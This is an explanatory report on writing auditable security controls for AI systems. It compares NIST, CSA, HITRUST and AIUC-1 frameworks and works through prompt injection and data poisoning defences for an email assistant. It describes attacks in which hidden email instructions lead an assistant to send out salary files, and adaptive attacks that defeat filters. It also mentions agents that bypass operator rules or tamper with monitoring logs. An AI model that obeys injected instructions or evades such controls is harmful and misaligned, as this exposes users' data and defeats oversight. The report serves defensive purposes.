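Mistakes in mappings can be easy to spot. Open Security Architecture's crosswalk links MDS-09, the matrix's control on signing models, to NIST controls on privacy policy and the purposes of processing personal information, but not to SI-7, the obvious match, which covers software integrity. A change in numbering between versions of the matrix might explain this, but a company relying on the crosswalk would still collect the wrong evidence.

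### What "maps to ISO 42001" tells a buyer

A supplier that writes "our controls map to ISO 42001" is claiming only that somebody found related clauses in the standard for at least some of its controls. The phrase does not mean that the supplier is certified, that an auditor has examined anything, or that the controls work. It also does not show how much of the standard the controls cover. For example, a supplier's 60 mapped controls could all relate to the same eight clauses, leaving the other 29 clauses with no control.

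The most useful mapping for a buyer to request is therefore one in the opposite order, with every ISO clause in the first column and the supplier's control, the relation and the evidence beside it, so that gaps appear as empty rows. The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) has this layout. It lists a rationale and a relation for each clause of ISO 42001, with "No Relationship" where the framework's own catalog has no matching control. The buyer should also check which versions the mapping compares, because AIUC-1 and the matrix have both changed within the past year.

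Mapping to a law takes more care than mapping to a voluntary standard. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares ISO 42001, NIST's risk framework and the EU AI Act, and argues that a mapping can fail unnoticed when two documents differ in legal force, in what they govern or in what they mean by risk. For example, a supplier may have a thorough risk assessment that covers lost revenue and stolen data. A mapping could link it to the Act's risk management requirement because the topics match, although the Act is mainly concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. The supplier could then submit the assessment without having considered the people its system might hurt.

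## Whether existing controls already cover most AI risks

A company with a mature SP 800-53 program could reasonably ask whether it needs an AI catalog, overlay or profile. If its existing controls cover most of the risk from AI, it only has to make sure they extend to its AI systems. Otherwise, it could pass every audit and still have a serious gap. The answer depends on what "cover" means, and people probably disagree partly because they use the word in different senses.

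### The argument for coverage

The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems are software running on ordinary infrastructure.
2. Many attacks on them use ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, unpatched libraries and accounts with too much access.
3. General controls are technology-neutral, so a rule like "give each account only the access it needs" works for a model as well as for a payroll database.

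The conclusion is that existing baselines, properly applied, cover most of the risk.

NIST comes close to saying that existing controls cover most AI risks. Its page of use cases for the overlays describes SP 800-53 as a foundation for managing AI risk "using methods similar to those required for any type of software". In the AI profile, Megas and colleagues list several ways corrupted or leaked data can harm a model, then write that the mitigations, encryption and backups, "remain the same" as for other software.

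NIST does not go as far as concluding that existing controls already cover most AI risks. Its 2025 concept paper describes these risks as "distinct from traditional software", especially for model integrity, training data and misuse, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). Existing controls may still apply, because an organization can manage a new risk with a familiar method. That is a good reason to keep using the catalog, but it doesn't show that the controls a company has already selected are enough.

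Judging by what they offer, the Cloud Security Alliance and HITRUST take the opposite position. The Alliance publishes a separate catalog for AI and is building certification on it, and HITRUST sells an AI security certification. Both sell assurance, so they benefit if customers believe that general controls are inadequate. They may still be right, and NIST also has a stake in the question as the publisher of SP 800-53. However, 207 of the 247 controls in the Alliance's AI catalog (84%) came from its general cloud catalog, which is fairly good evidence that AI controls do not differ sharply from earlier ones.

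### How far the premises hold

The premise about infrastructure is the strongest of the three, because a company that secures its servers and accounts badly will not secure its model. The premise about ordinary weaknesses holds for only some threats.

| Threat | Does the attacker need an ordinary weakness? | General safeguards that help |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Usually, such as a hijacked account | Access limits, logging, dual authorization |
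| Data poisoning | For stored data, yes; for data from public websites, no | Access limits, checks on sources |
| Evasion | No, a permitted input is enough | Input checks, human review |
| Model extraction | No, a customer account is enough | Query limits, monitoring |
| Training-data leakage | No, ordinary questions may be enough | Removing sensitive data before training |
| Prompt injection | No, a message that the model reads is enough | Limits on what the model can do |

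Encryption and backups do not fully protect training data from poisoning. An attacker can put misleading pages on the web and wait for a company to collect them as training data, without ever accessing the company's storage. The company then encrypts and backs up data that is already poisoned.

Supporters of relying on existing controls could argue that most real incidents are still ordinary break-ins. This may well be true for a company that only uses a chatbot to draft letters. The argument is weaker for a company whose agents read email from strangers and can make payments, because an attacker can use an agent's legitimate access instead of breaking in.

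Some incidents involve no attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, is about agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take, and in doing so get around the operator's rules or security measures. The threats NIST lists for SP 800-53 include hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters and structural failures. An agent that gets around a restriction to finish its task does not fit any of these well.

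Even so, NIST, NSA and CISA give some support to both sides. They tie their ten voluntary practices to outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework and write that these incidents show the importance of traditional security but also raise "novel considerations", mainly because agents act on their own and the most advanced are skilled at hacking. One of the ten practices is to validate and secure the monitoring itself. Security teams already protect their logs from intruders, but they don't normally expect the program they are monitoring to interfere with those logs.

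Many general controls work well because of features that ordinary software has and models lack, although their wording is technology-neutral and NIST calls them "flexible and customizable". Megas and colleagues compare a service that retrieves records from a conventional database with one that uses AI to search by meaning. A company can tightly control what the conventional service returns, but has more trouble controlling what the AI service returns. Access control can still work if the company restricts each search to documents that the user may already read. But someone has to know to put that restriction on the document store, because a login page for the chatbot would not have the same effect.

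Fixing a flaw is another example. A company can usually patch a server without changing what the server does. But if a model shares a weakness with its earlier versions, Megas and colleagues warn that creating a resistant replacement may be "non-trivial". A control that sets a 30-day deadline for fixing flaws would still apply to the model, even if nobody could meet the deadline.

### What NIST's drafts show

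NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI is a useful test because it applies individual controls to AI. Six of its 11 worked controls are not in the moderate baseline. They cover:

- threat modeling and vulnerability analysis by developers
- quality metrics for development
- reuse of information about earlier threats and weaknesses
- detection of denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system
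- prevention of exfiltration
- detection of unauthorized commands

All six are already in SP 800-53, and NIST rewords none of the 11 requirements, so the catalog already had every control NIST wanted. But the coverage argument's conclusion is about baselines, and its opponents have the stronger case here because a company with only the moderate baseline would lack more than half of those controls.

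The first three missing controls are about how developers build a system. A company that thinks of itself as a buyer of software can easily overlook them, even if it fine-tunes its own models. NIST assumes in its entries that the same methods apply whether the company, another team or an outside supplier does the development.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the baseline covers 45% of AI security because it contains five of the 11 controls. NIST chose the 11 as examples and left out most of the baseline, including controls that work for AI without further guidance. Adding the six missing controls to the 287 items in the moderate baseline gives a very different figure:

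287 ÷ (287 + 6) = 98%

The same draft can support a figure of 45% or 98%, depending on which controls one counts. Both figures would change as NIST worked through its 48 further candidates. NIST calls that list incomplete and asks whether SP 800-53 needs new controls, so the claim that the catalog already contains every control needed is also provisional.

The AI profile gives a broader test. A count of how often the Secure column of the December 2025 draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" gives these results:

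| Function | Rows where standard practices apply | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 18 of 31 | 58% |
| Identify | 10 of 21 | 48% |
| Protect | 9 of 22 | 41% |
| Detect | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| Respond | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| Recover | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| All | 57 of 106 | 54% |

The count leaves out two rows in Detect. One applies standard practices only to AI activity that a human starts, and the other makes the same point about outside suppliers without using the phrase.

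So NIST's reviewers thought ordinary practice was enough for slightly more than half of the outcomes. The result looks much worse for the coverage argument when the rows are grouped by priority:

| Priority under Secure | Rows where standard practices apply | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (High) | 2 of 23 | 9% |
| 2 (Moderate) | 8 of 33 | 24% |
| 3 (Foundational) | 47 of 50 | 94% |

The two high-priority rows are on supplier risks and stored data. Megas and colleagues had something to add about AI for nearly every other outcome they rated high priority. This pattern is partly circular, because they may have given an outcome that rating because AI changes it. Still, the 54% comes mostly from outcomes that NIST judged less important for securing AI.

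The 54% is also somewhat too high, because in 14 of the 57 rows the general column beside the phrase has material about AI that applies to more than one Focus Area. For example, the row on checking identities, PR.AA-02, has only the phrase under Secure, but its general column recommends cryptographic signatures to tie agents to their credentials. Leaving those 14 rows out of the count gives 43 of 106, or 41%.

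However, advice about AI does not mean that an existing control has failed. Much of it extends familiar work, for example by adding model settings to the software configuration records a company already keeps. The profile is better evidence that security teams need guidance than that they need a new set of controls.

### Three meanings of "cover"

Saying that a control covers an AI risk can mean that its wording applies to the risk, that practitioners know how to apply it, or that applying it reduces the risk. The wording may apply even if practitioners don't know how to use the control, and they may know how to use it even if doing so doesn't reduce the risk.

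Mappings from AI risks to existing controls mostly show which controls are relevant, not whether they work. For example, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, links 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

CM-4, the SP 800-53 control on impact analyses, is an example of the difference. It requires an organization to analyze how a change would affect security and privacy before making it. Suppose the employer with the résumé-screening tool in NIST's scenario updates its model every month with new hiring results. Each update is a change to the system, so CM-4 applies as worded.

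Knowing how to carry out the analysis is harder. An engineer cannot read a model's new weights and work out which résumés would get a high score, as they could work out from a firewall rule what traffic it would let through. In the outline, NIST expands the analysis to include the model's behavior, because even minor configuration changes can alter it significantly, but does not explain how to analyze that behavior. In the profile, Megas and colleagues write that it can be "difficult (or impossible)" to predict a change's effects without making it and testing the result.

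The employer therefore needs to test the update before it affects real applicants. The control enhancement CM-4(1) calls for a separate test environment and is one of NIST's 48 candidates for the overlay. An experienced team might think to set one up without the enhancement, but a team that treated CM-4 as a form to fill in each month would not.

The control reduces risk only if the test detects the problem. Suppose the employer keeps 300 résumés that contain known tricks for fooling the model. The current model gives high scores to 12 of them and the updated one to 45, so the employer rejects the update and avoids the added risk. But if applicants have found a new trick that none of the 300 résumés contains, the update could pass the test and still make the tool easier to fool. An auditor who checked only that the employer had done the analysis would see the same evidence in both cases.

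Monitoring has a similar problem even when a team knows what to do. SI-4(2), on automated tools for real-time analysis, is in the moderate baseline, and NIST's added discussion extends it to attempts at poisoning and evasion. Suppose the employer receives 5,000 résumés a month, 50 of which contain hidden manipulation. A detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

- manipulated résumés flagged: 0.80 × 50 = 40
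- honest résumés flagged: 0.05 × 4,950 ≈ 248

Only about one flagged résumé in seven is a real attempt, and ten manipulated résumés get through. The employer could manage this by having a person read all 288 flagged résumés. A service with the same control but a thousand times as many inputs would need a far better detector or many more reviewers.

NIST makes a related distinction in SP 800-53 between how strong a control's function is and how confident one can be in it. A company may have trouble with both for AI. The detector above is only moderately strong, and the company would know that only if it had tested the detector on realistic examples.

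Confidence in a control can also go out of date. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. SP 800-53 already includes continuous monitoring as CA-7, so the proof doesn't by itself require a new control. But it is a reason not to assume that a control will be effective for a whole year because it worked on the day of the audit. The employer, for example, would have to keep adding new tricks to its 300 test résumés.

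### Why a share of controls is not a share of risk

Supporters and critics of existing controls both like to give percentages, such as the 84% of the Alliance's catalog that came from cloud computing. Such figures ignore how much risks differ in likelihood and in the damage they would do. A simple measure of a risk is its expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. The share of risk that a set of controls removes is then

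share removed = sum of (reduction × expected loss) ÷ sum of expected losses,

where each reduction is the fraction of a loss that the controls prevent.

Consider an invented company whose agent answers customers' email and can issue refunds. It has identified 20 controls it needs.

| Threat | Controls needed | In place | Expected yearly loss without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to servers | 12 | 12 | $200,000 |
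| Hijacked staff accounts | 7 | 7 | $200,000 |
| Prompt injection through customers' email | 1 | 0 | $400,000 |

The company has 95% of its controls in place. If they prevent 80% of the losses from the first two threats, they save $320,000 of the $800,000 at risk, or 40%. Reporting that the company is "95% covered" would be very misleading about its exposure, even though the figure is accurate for its controls.

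The example also supports the view that existing controls cover most AI risks. The missing control might be a requirement that a staff member approve refunds above $50. This is an ordinary use of dual authorization, which was in SP 800-53 long before anyone worried about prompt injection. If it prevented three-quarters of the loss from prompt injection, it would save $300,000, almost as much as the other 19 controls together. Prompt injection is the hardest threat to write a control for, but an old control can still limit the damage if it is applied in the right place.

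Real companies rarely have figures this neat, and the losses change over time. An attacker who finds the servers well protected may try the agent instead, so good conventional security can increase the share of the remaining risk that comes from AI. The list of threats is also growing, so a company that assessed its coverage using the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy should check that assessment against the new draft.

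The argument that existing controls already cover most AI risks is most persuasive for a company whose AI has no access to secrets and no power to act. For a company with capable agents or valuable models, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the catalog already contains most of the controls it needs, but that the company's baseline probably omits some important ones and its staff may not know how to apply the rest to AI. NIST's drafts do not measure how much any of these controls reduces successful attacks, so they cannot show how much risk remains. A company can roughly estimate its own remaining risk by testing whether its current controls would stop the few AI incidents that would cost it most.

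## Writing controls for threats without a reliable defence

An auditor needs to be able to mark a control as met or not met. This is straightforward if the control requires a company to review access to its model weights every 30 days. But an auditor can't mark a control as met if it requires the company to prevent prompt injection, because no known filter or training method stops every attack. The company can still write controls for prompt injection that an auditor can check, but they have to require less than stopping every attack.

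### The state of defenses against prompt injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says it is very possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing enforces a boundary between the two. The post therefore warns that the resemblance to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form, is misleading. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which stop the database from treating data as a command. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, similarly suggests designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text.

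Measurements support this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack agents built on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which helped them, but they also had to conceal the attack.

A rate of 0.5% is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

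1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each malicious email independently has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 200 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker may learn from failures or keep sending a message that never works, but the rate for a single attempt clearly understates the danger.

Added defenses that work against a fixed set of attacks often do badly against attackers who adapt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes two earlier studies of adaptive attacks. In one, the attacks succeeded more than half the time against eight published defenses, and in the other, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter blocked every attack in a fixed set, but 28% of attacks that adapted to it succeeded. The newest of these studies, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*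 (November 2026), found that even the most robust models are vulnerable to its strongest automated attacker.

Safeguards outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could get models to disclose protected information. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter on the model's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Filtering out a known secret is probably easier than detecting malicious instructions, because software can search an answer for the secret, but nobody can list every possible malicious instruction. In *AutoDojo*, of five defenses that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks, only Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make, also withstood the adaptive ones.

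### Six forms a control can take

A control for prompt injection can take forms other than a guarantee to stop it. The table has an invented example of each of six forms, all for an assistant that reads email.

| Form | Example | What an auditor can verify | How a company can comply and stay exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required outcome | The assistant never obeys instructions in an email | The attacks tried during the audit failed | Nobody tried the attack that works |
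| Named mechanism | A filter checks all incoming mail | The filter is on and blocks a sample attack | Attackers reword their messages |
| Testing at intervals | Outside testers attack the assistant every quarter | Dates, methods, results and fixes | The testers use only old attacks |
| Damage limit | The assistant cannot open payroll files | The server refuses the request | The attack uses a permitted action |
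| Detection and response | Analysts investigate refused requests within four hours | Alerts, response times, a staged attack | The attack sets off no alert, or finishes first |
| Signed acceptance | An executive signs a statement of the remaining risk | Signature, date and contents | Signing makes no attack harder |

If a control requires an outcome that no defence can reliably achieve, every company that uses a language model would fail it if the auditor applied it literally. In practice, the auditor will probably accept weaker evidence, such as a year without a known incident, and nobody will be able to tell from the wording how much weaker. Adding a number, such as "no more than 2% of attempts", improves the control only if the control also specifies who makes the attempts and how.

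Controls that name a specific mechanism, such as a filter, are the easiest to audit, because the evidence is usually a setting on a screen. The mechanisms are often worth having, since a filter stops careless attackers and makes careful ones work harder. But David C is wary of filters that look for known malicious phrases, because an attacker can rephrase a message in endless ways, and advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

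How a defence is tested matters more than how often. The filter in *AutoDojo* would have passed every quarterly test that reused the fixed attacks. Test length also matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the strongest defences that relied on the model failed only after 247 to 277 rounds of attack, so a tester who stopped after 200 would have reported that they worked.

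David C puts the most weight on limiting damage through safeguards that don't depend on a language model. If an assistant can use tools, the worst result of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. This suggests an audit test that requires no skill at fooling models. The tester takes over the assistant's account, tries each forbidden action directly, and checks whether the servers refuse it. The result will stay the same unless somebody changes the permissions or the software that enforces them.

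Detection can work because attackers usually need several tries. David C recommends logging enough to spot these attempts, including failed tool calls, which may be the first sign that someone is refining an attack. But the response has to be fast, because copying a confidential file into an email takes seconds. An analyst who reads the alert the next morning can only limit the consequences.

Requiring one person to sign an acceptance of the remaining risk gives them a reason to ask what could still go wrong. If they refuse, the company has to add safeguards or drop the feature. The signed statement should describe specific harms. An executive could sign "management accepts the residual risk of AI" without knowing that the assistant can read the payroll folder, and an auditor who only checks for a signature would be satisfied.

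### How four frameworks word it

The four frameworks compared here use different forms of control. The table summarizes their main controls on prompt injection, drawn from the Cloud Security Alliance's catalog, HITRUST's requirements for its AI security certification, SP 800-53, and LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, which restates the January 2026 version of AIUC-1.

| Control | Requirement, in brief | Form | What it leaves open |
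|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix, AIS-15 | Enable the model to tell users' instructions from data and system instructions | Outcome | How often the model may get it wrong |
| HITRUST, input filtering | Filter inputs for suspicious patterns before the model processes them | Mechanism | How many attacks the filter must catch |
| HITRUST, model least privilege | Give generative models only the data and capabilities they need | Damage limit | Which ones they need |
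| SP 800-53, SI-10 | Check the validity of chosen inputs | Mechanism | Which inputs, and what makes them valid |
| SP 800-53, SI-15 | Check that chosen programs' output matches what is expected | Mechanism | What to expect |
| AIUC-1, B001 | Have qualified outsiders test resistance to prompt injection | Testing | What result is good enough |
| AIUC-1, B002 | Detect and respond to injection attempts in real time | Detection and response | How many attempts it must detect |
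| AIUC-1, B006 | Restrict an agent's access and actions to its declared purpose | Damage limit | How narrow the purpose must be |

AIS-15 is the most ambitious, calling for mechanisms "enabling the model to clearly distinguish" these kinds of text, which current models can't reliably do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is much more modest. It suggests putting border markers around users' text, labeling data, using standard templates, and checking the format automatically. Suppose an auditor looks at 40 stored prompts and finds the markers in every one. The company has followed the advice, and the markers do make attacks harder, but the model may still obey an instruction in the marked text that it should ignore. The guidance also mentions tests with adversarial inputs but doesn't set an acceptable error rate. The control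 would be more accurate if it required the markers and the tests and left out "clearly distinguish".

Two other controls in the matrix would do more to help a company limit damage. AIS-13 requires an AI system's tools and plugins to run in isolated environments. The guidance for AIS-11, the control on agents' boundaries, recommends setting each agent's limits according to its role and the sensitivity of the data, and trying to break through those limits in penetration tests.

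Bregkou lists AIUC-1's lack of a counterpart to AIS-15 as one of its gaps, but this is less serious than it sounds, because AIUC-1 addresses prompt injection through testing, detection, filtering and limits on what agents can do. A company that did all of this well would be better protected than one that only put markers in its prompts. AIUC-1 also has a control written as an outcome, D003, which requires safeguards to prevent an AI system's tool calls from taking unauthorized actions. But D004 adds outside testing of those tool calls at least every three months, so an auditor has recent results to examine. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company must keep up the quarterly testing for its certificate to stay valid.

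HITRUST's two requirements differ greatly in value. HITRUST suggests testing input filtering by reviewing the system's configuration to confirm that inputs are filtered before they reach the model. A filter that caught one attack in 30 would pass this test. Assessors can also look at how the company measures the filter's effectiveness, and a separate requirement calls for at least monthly monitoring to confirm that filters work as expected, but neither sets a minimum catch rate.

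The wording may also miss attacks that arrive by email. HITRUST's page *Prompt injection* describes an adversary who "crafts malicious user prompts", which fits a person typing into a chatbot better than a stranger whose email an assistant reads. The filtering requirement covers "user inputs" from any source, including attachments. A sensible assessor would include incoming email, but a company could argue that a message its software fetched is not a user input.

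Least privilege is the stronger requirement because it covers both the data a model can reach and the capabilities it gets through tools, such as messaging. It also subjects the model to the company's normal rules for approving, reviewing and revoking access.

SP 800-53 fits worst as written. Programmers mostly use SI-10 for fields with clear rules, such as a date that must exist or a quantity that must be positive. A hostile email breaks no such rule because it is a valid email. The catalog's enhancement named for injection, SI-10(6), doesn't help either, because its discussion recommends parameterized interfaces, which have no equivalent inside a language model. NIST listed SI-10 and SI-15 as candidates for its overlay on predictive AI and left SI-10(6) out. In the generative AI volume, NIST should probably explain why SI-10(6) doesn't work for prompts, because a company searching the catalog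 for "injection" will find it first.

SI-15 is more promising for outputs with a fixed form. If an assistant may return only a date and a room number, software can reject everything else. SI-15 helps much less with free-text replies, and none of NIST's three baselines includes it.

None of these controls has a pass mark. HITRUST, for example, requires companies to assess a new model's security before it goes into service and at least once a year, and then to treat the risks they find in an "appropriate" way. A company whose assistant obeyed 90 of 100 malicious emails could comply by documenting a modest improvement.

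### Rewriting a weak control for an email assistant

Suppose a company with 300 employees gives each of them an assistant that summarizes incoming mail, searches shared files, and writes and sends replies. Its security plan has this control:

> The organization prevents prompt injection.

The company would probably offer a clean incident record and an invoice for a filter as evidence, but neither would show what happens when an email gets past the filter.

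A better control starts from the worst case. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the shared files for salaries and emails them out. To do this, it has to read the email, access the files and send a message. The assistant can't do its job without reading email, so the company has to restrict its file access and its ability to send messages.

David C quotes a useful rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the company's files, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. A control based on this rule might run:

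> Once the email assistant opens a message or attachment containing text from outside the company, the servers refuse its requests for shared files and other email threads until the session ends. The assistant cannot send email. An employee sends each draft after seeing all recipients, the full text and any attachments. Before any change to the model, its tools or its permissions, and at least every three months, outside testers who know how the safeguards work make 600 or more injection attempts, building on their earlier ones. If any attempt opens a forbidden file or sends an email without approval, the head of IT disables the tool involved the same day. If the assistant follows injected instructions in more than 5% of attempts, the head of IT reviews its design within ten working days. An analyst investigates every refused request within four working hours and can suspend the assistant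 for that mailbox. The chief operating officer signs a statement of what an attacker could still do, which expires after 12 months or as soon as the assistant gets a new tool or permission.

Unlike the original control, the first two items can be clearly judged "met" or "not met". An auditor can open an outside email in a test mailbox, use the assistant's account to request a salary file, then try to send a message. If the request or the message goes through, the company has failed, however good its filter is.

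The phrase "containing text from outside" matters because employees forward messages to each other, and a rule based only on the sender's address would treat a forwarded attack as internal. Even with this phrase, the rule can still miss pasted text, because the servers can't always identify where it came from. The company should include that weakness in the signed statement.

Employee approval is a weaker control than it appears. Someone who sends 60 drafts a day will soon stop reading the recipient line. The company can measure this by planting drafts with a wrong recipient or an unexpected attachment. If staff catch only 12 of 40, the company shouldn't rely much on the approval step. It might decide in advance to redesign the approval screen if staff catch fewer than 36.

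The figure of 600 attempts comes from a rule of thumb in statistics. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 ÷ n.

For 600 attempts, the bound is 0.5%. It applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried, and adaptive attempts aren't fully independent, so it can guide how many attempts to make but isn't a guarantee. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the longest-lasting defence that relied on the model survived 277 rounds, which is also fewer than 600.

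The control has two thresholds because an assistant that obeys an attacker hasn't necessarily done any harm. If it requests a salary file and the server refuses, the safeguard has worked even though the model failed. The 5% limit for obeying an attacker is a judgment. It lies within the range of attack success rates in the public competition, so a good model could probably meet it, and the company should lower it as models improve. The limit for forbidden actions is zero because ordinary software enforces those restrictions, so a single success means that software is misconfigured or broken.

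These restrictions make the assistant less useful. It can no longer look up the price list in the shared files while answering a customer's email. The company could fix this by putting the price list in a folder that the assistant can always read, since customers may see the prices anyway. Before making any such exception, the company should ask whether it would mind if the sender of the email read the file.

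The signed statement would mainly cover harm through permitted actions. An injected email could still make the assistant write a false summary, for example that a regular supplier has new bank details. No file would leave the company and no server would block a request, but an employee who trusted the summary might pay a thief. The accounts department therefore needs its own rule, such as phoning the supplier at a known number before changing payment details.

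### Data poisoning

Controls on data poisoning have a different weakness: nobody can easily tell whether an attack has succeeded. Someone testing the email assistant soon knows whether a forbidden message went out, but a poisoned model may behave normally for months until it receives the input the attacker chose.

HITRUST requires an organization to check data for anomalies before using it to train or tune a model or adding it to the model's prompts, and to remove any anomalous entries. An assessor can confirm that the organization ran the check and deleted what it found. But if an attacker's records look ordinary, the check can miss them even when the organization carries it out correctly.

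The company can learn something by planting its own poisoned records. Suppose it adds 50 to a dataset and the check finds 35 of them, or 70%. If the same check also finds 14 records that a real attacker planted, a rough estimate of the attacker's total is

14 ÷ 0.70 = 20,

which leaves six undetected. This assumes that the real records are as easy to find as the planted ones, and a careful attacker will try to make them harder. The estimate is therefore probably too low, and a check that finds no real poison at all shows very little.

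Because detecting poisoned data is so uncertain, a good control would limit the damage it can do. A company can accept data only from named sources, keep the previous model ready to restore, and have a person make decisions where a mistake would be serious. An auditor can verify each of these measures without knowing whether the data is poisoned.

### Whether such controls give false comfort

Carefully worded controls could still make companies less safe. A customer who sees "input filtering" and "prompt injection testing" marked as met may conclude that the supplier has solved prompt injection. The supplier may believe it too, and connect the assistant to the payroll system, which it would never have done without the filter. David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into their websites without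 protecting them.

Even without a reliable defence, a company can measure how well it has limited the damage. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts tool calls, on agents in three applications. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in Slack, 19% in banking and never in a workspace application, for an average of about 26%. With it, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and attacks adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

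This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers wrote the adaptive attack by hand, so a stronger attacker might do better, and the workspace application left no room for improvement. The paper calls the contrast with defenses inside the model "suggestive, not conclusive". A 2.6% attack success rate would also leave a company that receives many attacks at risk. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would give an attacker a 93% chance of at least one success.

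It is therefore more useful to measure how much an attacker gains from a successful attack. If the email assistant could once access 80,000 shared files and can now access only the thread it is reading, the company has a measure that doesn't depend on how clever the next attack is. The measure holds only while those permissions stay restricted, and a manager may restore access for a busy week and forget to remove it. A monthly review of the assistant's account would catch that.

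The objection is therefore right about filters and tests that a company reports without results, but much weaker against tested limits on what the assistant can do. A supplier could avoid most of the false comfort by telling customers what an attacker who controlled the assistant could still reach, instead of reporting only that it met the control. Some customers will find that the attacker could still reach too much. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. An assistant that reads strangers' email and also approves payments is probably such a case, and the company's chief operating officer should refuse to sign off on it.

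## Dividing responsibility among model, platform and application providers

The company in the last section can restrict what its email assistant does, but only the model provider can screen the model's training data or retrain the model to resist attacks. Most companies that offer AI products are in the same position, so they have to work out which controls are theirs and which belong to a supplier.

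Cloud computing has a standard for dividing security responsibility, the shared responsibility model, which assigns each task to the cloud provider or the customer, depending on what the customer rents. The table summarizes Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*. In the table, IaaS, PaaS and SaaS stand for infrastructure, platform and software as a service.

| What needs protection | Rented servers (IaaS) | Rented platform (PaaS) | Finished application (SaaS) |
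|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Data, devices and accounts | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Some tasks need both the customer and the cloud provider. For example, the customer typically chooses the minimum password length and the provider enforces it, as HITRUST explains in its guide to inheritance.

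A customer of an ordinary cloud service can take more control by renting fewer layers of the service. For example, a bank that dislikes a provider's operating system settings can rent only the servers and configure the operating system itself. Customers can't take over training safeguards this way. Even a company that runs a model on its own servers can't screen the training data, because the model provider has already finished training. The company would have to train its own model, which few companies can afford.

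It is also harder to tell whose safeguard failed. Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer someone else's address. The model may have memorized the address in training, the chatbot may have found it in a document that the company should have removed, or an attacker's message may have got past the platform's filter. The user may have contributed too. Microsoft notes that what people type has a large influence on the output of generative AI.

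### Three ways to divide the work

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer includes the model, its training data and the servers that run it. The application layer connects the model to users, documents and other software, and the usage layer covers how people use the result. Microsoft expects both the platform and the application to have a safety system. The one in the platform filters harmful inputs and outputs, and the one in the application inspects what goes into the prompt and what passes between the model and its plugins.

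The customer's share of responsibility depends on the service. A customer that builds its own model on Microsoft's servers has to secure the model, the data and the application. If the customer uses the Azure AI platform instead, Microsoft shares responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration, but the customer can't tell from the word "shares" who has to test a tuned model.

In the AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance assigns five roles to companies rather than to tasks, and a company can have more than one role. A company that builds a chatbot on a model rented from a platform is an application provider to its users and an AI customer of the platform, so it may need two editions of the Alliance's guidance.

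The newest division is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open. It has five layers and eight kinds of actor. The table shows where four tasks fall in each scheme.

| Task | Microsoft's layer | AI Controls Matrix role | CoSAI's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Platform | Model provider | Model provider |
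| Host the model | Platform | Orchestrated service or cloud service provider | Platform |
| Connect the model to documents and tools | Application | Application provider | Application |
| Set rules for staff who use it | Usage | AI customer | Business and usage |

CoSAI's remaining layer, information, covers data and who owns it. Microsoft's scheme is the easiest to remember, but its platform layer combines training and hosting. This is a disadvantage when a cloud company hosts another firm's model, because the customer needs to know which company to ask about training data.

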